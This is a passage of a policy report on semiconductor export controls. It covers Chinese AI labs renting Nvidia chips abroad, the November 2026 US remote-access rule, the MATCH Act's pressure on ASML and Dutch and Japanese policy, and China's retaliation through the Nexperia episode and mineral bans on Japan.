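Critics argue that the controls gave China's own equipment industry the customers it had lacked. Despite years of government pressure to buy domestic machines, Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign ones because they worked better. Once they had to worry that their next foreign order might never arrive, slightly worse Chinese machines became more attractive.

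CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published in 2026, supports this argument with market shares. Chinese companies supplied about 10–15% of the equipment bought in China before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, passing the government's target of 30%. It reached 40% for etching and thin-film deposition equipment.

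The earlier CSIS paper is more sceptical. China set out to replace foreign equipment long before the controls, with a plan in 2006 and detailed targets in 2015. Chinese toolmakers' research spending was already growing very quickly, and they received large subsidies. The paper also notes that China came to dominate solar panel production without any American controls on the equipment. But it accepts that fear of controls mattered. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to the memory maker YMTC, the company had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its supply chain.

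That paper came out in late 2024, before most of the recent jump, so its data cannot rule out a large effect since then. But the market shares may exaggerate how much Chinese toolmakers have grown. If Chinese factories bought $85 billion of foreign equipment and $15 billion of Chinese equipment in a year of stockpiling, Chinese toolmakers would have a 15% share. If foreign purchases fell to $45 billion the next year and Chinese toolmakers' sales stayed the same, their share would rise to 25%. The end of stockpiling could therefore account for some of the increase. The controls probably sped up Chinese toolmaking, but nobody knows by how much.

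Most of the gains are also in equipment for older chips, and progress in lithography has been much slower. ASML still ships about 90% of the world's immersion machines. The Chinese government wanted domestic ones before 2025, but SMIC was still only testing its first in September 2025. That machine was designed for 28 nm chips, though SMIC hopes to make 7 nm chips with it through multi-patterning.

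A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML equipment. Turning the machine into a reliable product could take a long time. ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years on research and development before it could sell EUV machines at scale, according to IAPS. China may need less time because it knows the method works and can copy parts of it.

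The Netherlands is likely to keep its leverage longer than Japan, because Chinese companies are advancing fastest in etching and deposition, which make up more than half of Japan's 2023 list of controlled equipment. They still need the Dutch company ASML for most of their immersion machines and for much of the maintenance, which each machine requires about every six months. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop both sales and servicing, but the Dutch trade minister says it goes "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

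## Has the shortage of chips slowed Chinese labs?

Chinese companies make at most a few per cent as much AI computing power as American ones, yet in July 2026 Moonshot released a model that ranked third in the world. This was possible partly because Chinese labs rent Nvidia chips in other countries, mainly in South-East Asia, as well as using chips made in China. The United States began to close this route only on 19 November 2026. Until then, the shortage had clearly limited how many customers Chinese labs could serve, but it is less clear how much it had held back their models.

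### Training and serving

A lab uses chips to train a model and then to run the finished model for users, which is called serving or inference. Training largely determines how capable the model is, so a lab short of chips for training gets a weaker model or gets it later. A lab short of chips for serving has to turn customers away, slow down its answers or raise its prices.

Serving can use as much compute as training. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, against six for training. Take the earlier example of a model that just reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, with 50 billion parameters in use per token. Serving it would take as much compute as training it after

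10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 50 billion) = 100 trillion tokens.

The example model would reach that point in under ten days at the pace of Z.ai's anonymous trial in August. It would probably take longer, because servers can reuse their work on text they have already processed, and coding tools send the same files repeatedly. But serving a popular model can easily require chips that the lab had set aside for training the next one.

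Serving a model to users is also easier to move to weaker chips than training one. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and one faulty chip can hold up all the others. When a lab serves users, a small group of chips can handle each conversation separately.

### Where the shortage shows

Chinese technology companies were already rationing their AI services in June 2024 because they lacked chips, according to *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024). Two years later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within three days of launching Kimi K3. *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (ABC News, 2026) reports that demand had nearly reached the company's capacity, and *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) links the pause to China's wider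 difficulties with AI chips.

Moonshot's pause is good evidence that it was short of chips for serving users, though a sudden surge in demand can overwhelm even a well-supplied company. It is little evidence of a shortage in training, since Moonshot had already finished K3. The shortage hurt Moonshot more than K3's users, because other companies with enough chips could host the published weights.

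The shortage's effect on training is much harder to judge, because nobody knows how good K3 would have been if Moonshot had had twice as many chips. Analysts usually express the gap between the United States and China in months. If the first American model to score 60 on a test came out in January and the first Chinese one in August, the gap is seven months. By late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

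That is a forecast, and Ahmed attributes the danger to export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and American labs' efforts to stop distillation. A lack of chips would therefore explain only part of any nine-month gap. A lab that can learn from an American model's answers needs less compute to reach the same level, so stopping distillation could widen the gap even if the lab had as many chips as before.

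Judging by its releases, Moonshot was keeping up fairly well until the autumn. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a large improvement on K3 after only three months, though its slightly lower ranking shows that Moonshot was not catching up with the best American labs.

### Chinese chips and smaller models

Labs have responded to the shortage by using Chinese processors and by getting more out of each chip. The claims they make about this cover different jobs:

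- Meituan, a company best known for delivering food, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on Chinese processors. This is a claim about training.
- Z.ai uses more than 100,000 Chinese chips for serving. This does not show that it could train its next flagship on them.
- Z.ai also says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, released on 23 November with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. A smaller model usually saves compute in serving, and may save some in training.

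Meituan's claim matters most, because training is the harder job. If it is true, a Chinese company can train a large model without Nvidia's chips. We would still need to know how long the training took and how much better the model would have been if trained on Nvidia's chips before concluding that Moonshot or DeepSeek could switch without losing time.

Most Chinese labs do not seem to have switched away from Nvidia chips. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that Chinese developers still train on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. Poe Zhao, who writes about Chinese technology, says in the same article that Nvidia makes top-level work faster and easier but is no longer the only option. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a transition in stages, in which Chinese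 chips already run popular models but are only beginning to be used for training.

Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. In 2026 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a less powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. A licence published in the Federal Register (2026) caps a product's total shipments to China at half of what American customers have received, and requires buyers to screen anyone who wants to use the chips remotely. These conditions have complicated approvals, but according to China Money Network, Beijing is also reluctant to buy H200s while China's own chip industry is growing. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* reports that Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Chinese labs may therefore be short of chips partly because their own government wants them to buy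 from Huawei.

### How a lab rents chips abroad

Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to an office or data centre outside China. American officials confirmed in May 2026 that the rule still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). ByteDance would therefore need a licence to fill its own building in Malaysia with Nvidia's best chips.

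A Chinese lab could still rent the chips. A company from another country buys the servers, installs them in, say, the Malaysian state of Johor, and sells time on them. The lab logs in from Beijing or Shenzhen, trains its model and downloads the weights, which it can run on Chinese chips at home. According to Tom's Hardware, this was legal as long as a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware. The Biden administration had planned to restrict such arrangements, but the Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025.

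By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The economist Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese companies came to dominate the region's rental market.

Malaysia is the best-documented host of Nvidia chips used by Chinese developers. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Speedmatrix is connected to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access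 to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Moonshot also approached smaller cloud companies in Europe in the autumn of 2026. American law did not then stop these companies from selling Moonshot computing time, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Moonshot mostly wanted capacity to serve its models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

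Some labs may have used banned chips inside China as well. Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers there with Nvidia's B300 chips. Moonshot disputes this, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China, which Nvidia called far-fetched. If either report is right, Chinese labs had more compute than the official figures suggest, and a host government could have done nothing about the extra compute.

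There is no public sign that any host asked a Chinese lab how it would test the model it was training. The nearest thing to a limit on Chinese customers before mid-November came from Nvidia, which told its overseas cloud partners that at least 51% of their business had to be non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

### The American rule of November 2026

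Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to the rentals. By early August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). In November, Chinese companies hurried to reserve more overseas capacity before any new restrictions, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported a week before the rule took effect.

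According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for any shipment of such chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Japan is not one of these five countries, but a Japanese data centre with large Chinese customers comes under the worldwide requirement.

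"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For a given chip, this is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, the limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second,

or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A training run typically gets perhaps 40% of that peak speed, which comes to about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. The example model would take

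10²⁵ ÷ (2.6 × 10²²) ≈ 385 days

to train. With 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, it might take half as long. A lab could do useful experiments within the limit, but few labs would want to spend six months to a year training a model that only just reaches the EU's threshold. Garcia Herrero describes the limit as low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

The rule probably restricts training models more than serving them. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a training run between two buildings, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. But a lab could serve its customers in Germany and Brazil from separate sites, each below the limit.

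Reserving capacity early may also help the labs less than stockpiling helped Chinese chipmakers. A factory in Shanghai keeps the Dutch machines it bought before the rules changed, but a rented chip stays with its owner abroad. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk restrictions on future exports. The United States cannot easily take back the chips in Johor, but their owner will probably want to buy the next generation, which would give it a reason to comply.

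It is too early to know how strictly officials will apply the rule. They can grant licences, and Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

### Will the next models be late?

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would then arrive around July 2027 or later instead of January 2027. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers.

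If Moonshot released a major model once a year instead of every six months, its newest one would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before each release, if each new model were as good as the one it would otherwise have had by then. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce this added lag, and training a model with less compute would increase it.

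The sources' estimate could be too high because it assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot might find Chinese chips, smaller sites or licensed providers. Still, people close to a lab have given a clearer estimate of delay for this measure than for any other in this story.

Z.ai is already late in releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters that it had planned for November. The Business Times cites a source who attributes the delay partly to American labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The new rule had been in force for only a week when that report appeared, so it can't explain much of the delay so far, but the same source thinks it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

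If that happens, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay was due to chips and how much to distillation. Alibaba might be a useful comparison. If it lost its overseas compute too but had enough chips in China to keep Qwen on schedule, the shortage would look like a problem for startups that rent most of their compute.

### Could a host country have done this alone?

Malaysia had the means to restrict Chinese labs' use of its data centres. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in November, the Malaysian trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to any of them (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The ministry could have had a similar notice sent about Moonshot or Alibaba in the spring.

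Such a notice would probably have been little more than a nuisance for the labs. A lab that lost its servers in Johor could have looked for others in Thailand, Indonesia or Europe. It might have paid more, and it might have had to wait because other customers would already have booked many of the chips there. The American rule is much harder to escape because it applies to the chips wherever they go.

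Malaysia would also have lost a lot of investment by acting alone. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth about US$30 billion. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that operators had reserved half of some large electricity contracts for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia might now never be built. China was also one of Malaysia's largest foreign investors overall, with around RM38 billion over the same period, compared with RM60 billion from the United States.

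The Malaysian government still shows little enthusiasm for the restrictions. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the American rule but added that Malaysia remained open to investment, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said the government had not yet received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules, and could not simply accuse them.

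Losing Chinese customers may cost the hosts less than they fear. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that data centres in Asia have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300 chip fell by only 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November. But many Chinese customers may not have left yet, since existing data centres have until February to get a licence.

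A host that cared about safety might have done better to set conditions than to turn the labs away. Malaysia could have let Moonshot rent a large training cluster on the condition that it publish tests of the resulting model for dangerous abilities. Moonshot could have moved elsewhere, but running the tests might well have been cheaper. No host is known to have tried this. It would be harder now, because a lab can rent a large cluster in Johor only if Washington first grants the data centre a licence.

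## Who decides on the equipment controls, the allies or Washington?

Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking machines may soon need Washington's permission for much of their Chinese business, as Malaysian data centres already do. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would restrict ASML's business in China, would give American allies a few months to adopt matching controls before the American government imposed its own on their companies. The Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China is probably the strongest measure any middle power has taken against Chinese chipmaking, so it matters whether allies can still use such measures for their own aims, such as safer AI models.

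### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export rules can apply to a machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands and ships to Shanghai. Under one test, the exporter usually needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the machine's value. The American government can lower this threshold to zero for particular goods, so that a single controlled part is enough to require a licence. For example, a €60 million machine with €6 million of such parts is below the usual threshold, at 10%, but would need a licence if the threshold were zero.

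The foreign direct product rule goes further and can cover goods made abroad with American software, technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The United States used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei in Taiwan.

ASML's machines depend on American parts as well as American technology. The light in its immersion DUV machines comes from lasers that Cymer makes in San Diego. ASML has owned Cymer since 2013, but American export law still applies to whatever Cymer ships from California.

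Even so, Washington could not always overrule The Hague. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had checked an EUV machine and found that it did not pass the 25% threshold. They had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale to SMIC.

By late 2023 the United States was no longer relying on persuasion alone. The first Dutch rule on immersion machines had left out some slightly less precise models. The United States began requiring ASML to get an American licence to send these models to Chinese factories that make advanced chips if the machines had any American content, unless the exporting country had its own control on them. The Netherlands regained the right to issue the licences in September 2024 by adding the same models to its own list, and ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

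In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to many types of chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act could end that exemption.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China and restrict support for machines ASML has already delivered, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Support includes spare parts, repairs and software updates. The bill would also tighten restrictions on five Chinese companies, which MeriTalk lists as SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

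Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they miss the deadline, the Commerce Department has to act alone and extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies, as Manufacturing Dive explains. A version that went before a House committee in April was more patient. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out this timetable:

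- Within 90 days, American officials identify the most important equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Meanwhile, they ask allies to control both.
- By day 240, they either certify to Congress that every allied supplier has done so or name the countries that have not. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
- The United States then imposes its own controls on exports from the countries it has named.

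The committee's version also makes it very hard for a company to escape the controls by replacing its American parts. For shipments to the listed factories, it covers any foreign product that has any controlled American content or contains a chip that officials can presume was made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip, so ASML would gain little by switching laser suppliers. For the countrywide ban, officials could restrict how foreign companies use essential American components, for example by letting Cymer send lasers to the Netherlands only if ASML kept them out of machines for China.

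An ally that adopted the controls itself would keep its own licensing office but lose much of its freedom to decide. Its officials would have to refuse licences for the listed factories by default. If Washington later concluded that they had become too lenient, it would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days.

By 5 December 2026, the bill was close to passing. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that might not pass alone has a better chance as part of it. But congressional leaders had not yet published the combined text,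 and both chambers still had to vote on it.

Faisal gives the deadline for allies as 150 days, so the longer deadline seems to have been dropped. Negotiators did soften the rules on servicing. An earlier draft banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but they would now be able to do so with American permission.

CXMT may be the most important company on the list for Chinese labs, because memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei's AI processors. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says CXMT relies heavily on ASML's equipment and would lose production if ASML stopped delivering or servicing it. A sales ban only stops a chipmaker from adding immersion machines, but if the United States refused permission for servicing, CXMT could lose some of the capacity it already has.

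### What ASML and Tokyo Electron could lose

ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS, and about 16% in the United States. It has told investors to expect about 20% from China in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. That looks like a worst case, because $9 billion would be all of ASML's expected Chinese sales if the company sells about $45 billion of equipment and services a year.

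The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned parliament in November that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, Quell reports. The actual loss would depend on how many licences American officials granted and whether ASML could keep selling older machines that do not use immersion.

Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, depends even more on China, which accounted for roughly two-fifths of its sales in the year to March 2025. But it mainly makes machines for coating, etching and cleaning wafers, and a ban on immersion lithography would not directly affect these machines. The restrictions on individual Chinese factories are a bigger threat to the company because they could cover its equipment.

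American toolmakers already face many of these restrictions. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, complains in a statement from Senate Democrats that American rules are stricter than those of close allies and that this puts American companies last. American and allied toolmakers have conflicting interests, because a factory that cannot buy an American etching machine may buy a Japanese one.

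### How the allies have responded

The Dutch government has been trying to stop the bill since at least June, when ministers travelled to Washington for the second time in a short period. Sjoerdsma came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). By 24 September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was confident of a compromise, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026).

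The Dutch government's tone sharpened in November, when it told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during talks in Beijing that Washington must not dictate Dutch export policy (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Foreign Minister in Beijing*). Sjoerdsma told parliament the next day that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

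In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the United States could damage the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten announced on 4 December that the cabinet would send a letter too. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports that he called the MATCH Act extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. He also said that several European countries wanted to act together and that Europe should decide its own economic future.

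ASML has warned that a cut-off would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to a report in the trade newspaper Digitimes relayed by 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen quickly since the first controls.

CSIS argues that Japan and the Netherlands cannot simply join an American scheme, because new controls would need a long legislative process and neither country can restrict goods that are not listed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on exports with military uses. CSIS seems to overstate both obstacles. In 2023 both countries restricted chipmaking equipment that was not on the Wassenaar list. Japan's rules took effect two months after publication, and the Dutch extension of September 2024 took effect after one day. Both governments could probably meet a 150-day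 deadline if they wanted to. Their stronger reasons for refusing are lost sales, national sovereignty and the risk of Chinese retaliation.

### Have the allies just been carrying out American policy?

Much of the record suggests that the allies have followed Washington. The Dutch cancelled the licence for EUV exports to China after American pressure in 2019, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted broader controls only after the United States did in October 2022. In 2024 the Dutch took over a restriction that Washington was already enforcing. If the allies had acted purely on their own judgement, they would sometimes have moved first.

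But the allies have not followed Washington's instructions closely enough to satisfy supporters of the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress. *STATEMENT*, by the Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign policy group that backs the bill, says that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell and service machines containing American technology where American companies cannot.

Japan's controls took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the Netherlands waited nearly two years to cover the less precise immersion lithography machines. Chinese chipmakers used the delays to stockpile equipment.

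The allies' reluctance probably helped Chinese chipmakers, but the American rules had large gaps too. The United States also chose to exempt the Netherlands and Japan from the foreign direct product rule in 2024. The allies could move slowly partly because Washington preferred to negotiate.

Outsiders cannot measure all of the allies' influence because some of it is secret. CSIS says that both governments have often acted discreetly to stop toolmakers from supplying and servicing advanced Chinese factories, partly to avoid provoking China. The Dutch could, for example, quietly refuse a licence without any American request, and outsiders would not know that they had decided independently. Published figures on refusals, with the reasons for them, would show how often this happens.

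The EUV ban is the best evidence that an ally's decision can matter on its own. Washington asked for the ban but could not have imposed it under the usual threshold, if Reuters' account of the American check is right. If the Dutch had refused, American officials would have had to change their rules or accept the sale. For immersion machines, the Dutch have mostly influenced how soon and how broadly the restrictions applied. The MATCH Act would remove much of that influence.

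Washington is also divided. CSIS noted in the spring that the bill conflicted with the White House's wish for calmer trade relations with China. Jetten's plan to speak to Trump suggests the Dutch hoped the president would help them against Congress. Their lobbying may have contributed to the softer rules on servicing, but there is no public account of why the negotiators changed them.

### Could an ally trade controls for safer models?

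Suppose the Netherlands wanted Chinese labs to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. It could offer China easier access to immersion machines in return, or threaten to withhold more of them if the labs refused.

Even without the MATCH Act, such a deal would be awkward. ASML's customers are chipmakers such as SMIC, while the tests would be up to Moonshot or DeepSeek. Beijing would have to want the machines enough to order the labs to comply. It could do so, but it might wait for Chinese machines rather than let a foreign government set conditions for its labs.

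Washington could also block the offer. The Dutch cannot promise China a machine whose export American officials may stop, and the MATCH Act would extend that risk to every immersion machine. The committee's version of the bill lets officials lift American controls on an ally's exports once the ally has matching controls of its own, but it has no provision for lifting them if Chinese labs improve their safety testing.

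The Netherlands would not need American permission to make a threat, because the United States is unlikely to object if the Dutch sell China less. But the MATCH Act would leave the Dutch with less to withhold. They could still refuse to service machines in factories that make chips for cars and household appliances. That would hurt many Chinese companies with no connection to AI, and ASML would lose more of its business in China.

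Jetten, Berendsen and Sjoerdsma object to American control over Dutch policy and to the damage to ASML. The bill's sponsors want to slow China's military progress and protect American toolmakers. Neither side is publicly arguing about the safety of Chinese models. If Congress passes the bill, the Dutch and Japanese governments will have to decide within months whether to write the new restrictions themselves. Whichever they choose, they will lose most of the licences they could have offered Beijing in exchange for safety tests.

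## How does China retaliate, and does that deter governments?

If the Dutch and Japanese governments adopt the controls that the MATCH Act demands, they will have to deal with Beijing's response as well as Washington's. In October 2025 China blocked exports of a Dutch company's chips that carmakers needed, and since then it has stopped selling Japan several metals that go into magnets, cutting tools and chipmaking machines. When governments restricted DeepSeek's app, however, Chinese officials complained but took no known economic measures. A government that wants to influence a Chinese lab needs to know which response to expect.

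### What China can withhold

China often retaliates through export licences. It has tightened export controls on at least 16 minerals in recent years, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Seven of these are rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and heat-resistant coatings. China also controls exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers need for radar chips, LEDs and optical fibre. It produces nearly all the world's new gallium.

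Export licensing lets Chinese officials single out countries without announcing a ban. They can, for example, approve a shipment to Germany and leave an identical application for Japan unanswered. Chatham House's *China’s rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington’s military primacy* (2025) argues that Beijing can use such targeted restrictions to deter individual countries from helping the United States.

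China can also retaliate by refusing to buy from a country. It has stopped imports of Australian coal and Japanese seafood, and it advises its citizens against holidays in countries that have angered it. Chinese consumers sometimes add their own boycotts, which state media can encourage while officials deny involvement.

Blacklists are more precise. China's commerce ministry bars exporters from selling goods with possible military uses to foreign companies on its control list. It also has a milder monitoring list, to which it added 20 Japanese organisations in February 2026. Exporters can no longer use general licences to supply those organisations, according to Thomson Reuters' *China updates export control list including 20 Japanese entities* (2026).

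How quickly a cut-off hurts a buyer depends mostly on how much it has in stock and whether anyone else sells the product. Suppose a Japanese company uses ten tonnes of a metal a month and has 60 tonnes in its warehouse. If China cuts its supply by three-quarters, the company has to take 7.5 tonnes a month from the warehouse, so its stock will last eight months. A carmaker with two weeks' stock of a chip may have to stop production in the third week, even if the chip costs only a few cents, because the car can't leave the factory without it.

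When China refuses to buy, the damage depends on whether the seller can find other customers. A mining company can send its coal to India instead, but a winemaker that has spent years building a brand in China will have a much harder time finding other buyers.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes, which carmakers buy in huge numbers. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in 2024 and extended the restrictions to subsidiaries such as Nexperia in September 2025. American officials had told the Dutch government that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive should be replaced, according to the Associated Press (2025).

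On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had used since 1952. The order allowed the minister to block or reverse decisions by the chipmaker Nexperia that could harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly transferring money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee, at the request of members of Nexperia's board.

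China responded within days by restricting exports from all of Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe, but about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Customers therefore lost most of their supply at once. European Interest's *Dutch government suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to temporarily stop making one of its models in Mexico.

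The United States and China then reached a wider trade deal, in which China promised to let Nexperia's Chinese plants export again. Dutch officials held talks with the Chinese authorities, and on 19 November the minister suspended the order, seven weeks after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the measures China had already taken to restore supplies a show of goodwill.

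China's export block very probably contributed to the Dutch retreat, but it was not the only reason. As part of the same deal, Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, so the Dutch no longer had to protect Nexperia from American restrictions. The Dutch also backed down only after China had begun to allow chip exports again.

China also failed to get Nexperia back for Wingtech, because the Dutch court's measures did not depend on the minister's order. In November 2026 the court ordered further measures to protect Nexperia from interference by Wingtech (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia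 dispute*, 2026). The officials the court put in charge are now asking investors if they want to buy a stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

Meanwhile, Nexperia's Chinese unit began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025 and has gradually rebuilt its supply chain without the Dutch headquarters. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain. A Chinese court has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). The Dutch minister had intervened to keep Nexperia's production available to Europe, but a year later Europe had less control over the Chinese part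 of that production.

### China's measures against Japan

In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that Japan could deploy its armed forces if a Chinese attack on Taiwan threatened Japan's existence. China demanded a retraction and she refused. China then advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and reinstated a ban on Japanese seafood.

The more serious measures restricted exports. On 6 January 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) banned exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and to anyone whose purchases "could contribute to enhancing Japan's military capabilities". Under this wording a Japanese maker of washing machines might still get a licence, but the second category gives officials a reason to refuse almost any application. BOFIT's *With latest round of export bans, China-Japan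 economic relations deteriorate further* (2026), a note from a Bank of Finland institute, describes the ban more broadly, as an immediate end to all dual-use exports to Japan.

China also took action over dichlorosilane, a chemical used to make chips, according to DW's *China squeezes Japan on dual-use exports amid Taiwan spat* (2026). By the end of June it had banned dual-use exports to 40 Japanese organisations, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric. In May it detained two employees of the Fuji Electric group, accusing them of trying to take rare earth products out of the country.

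Trade data give a better idea than the official wording of what China actually withheld:

- China exported no dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths that go into high-performance magnets, to Japan in the first months of 2026.
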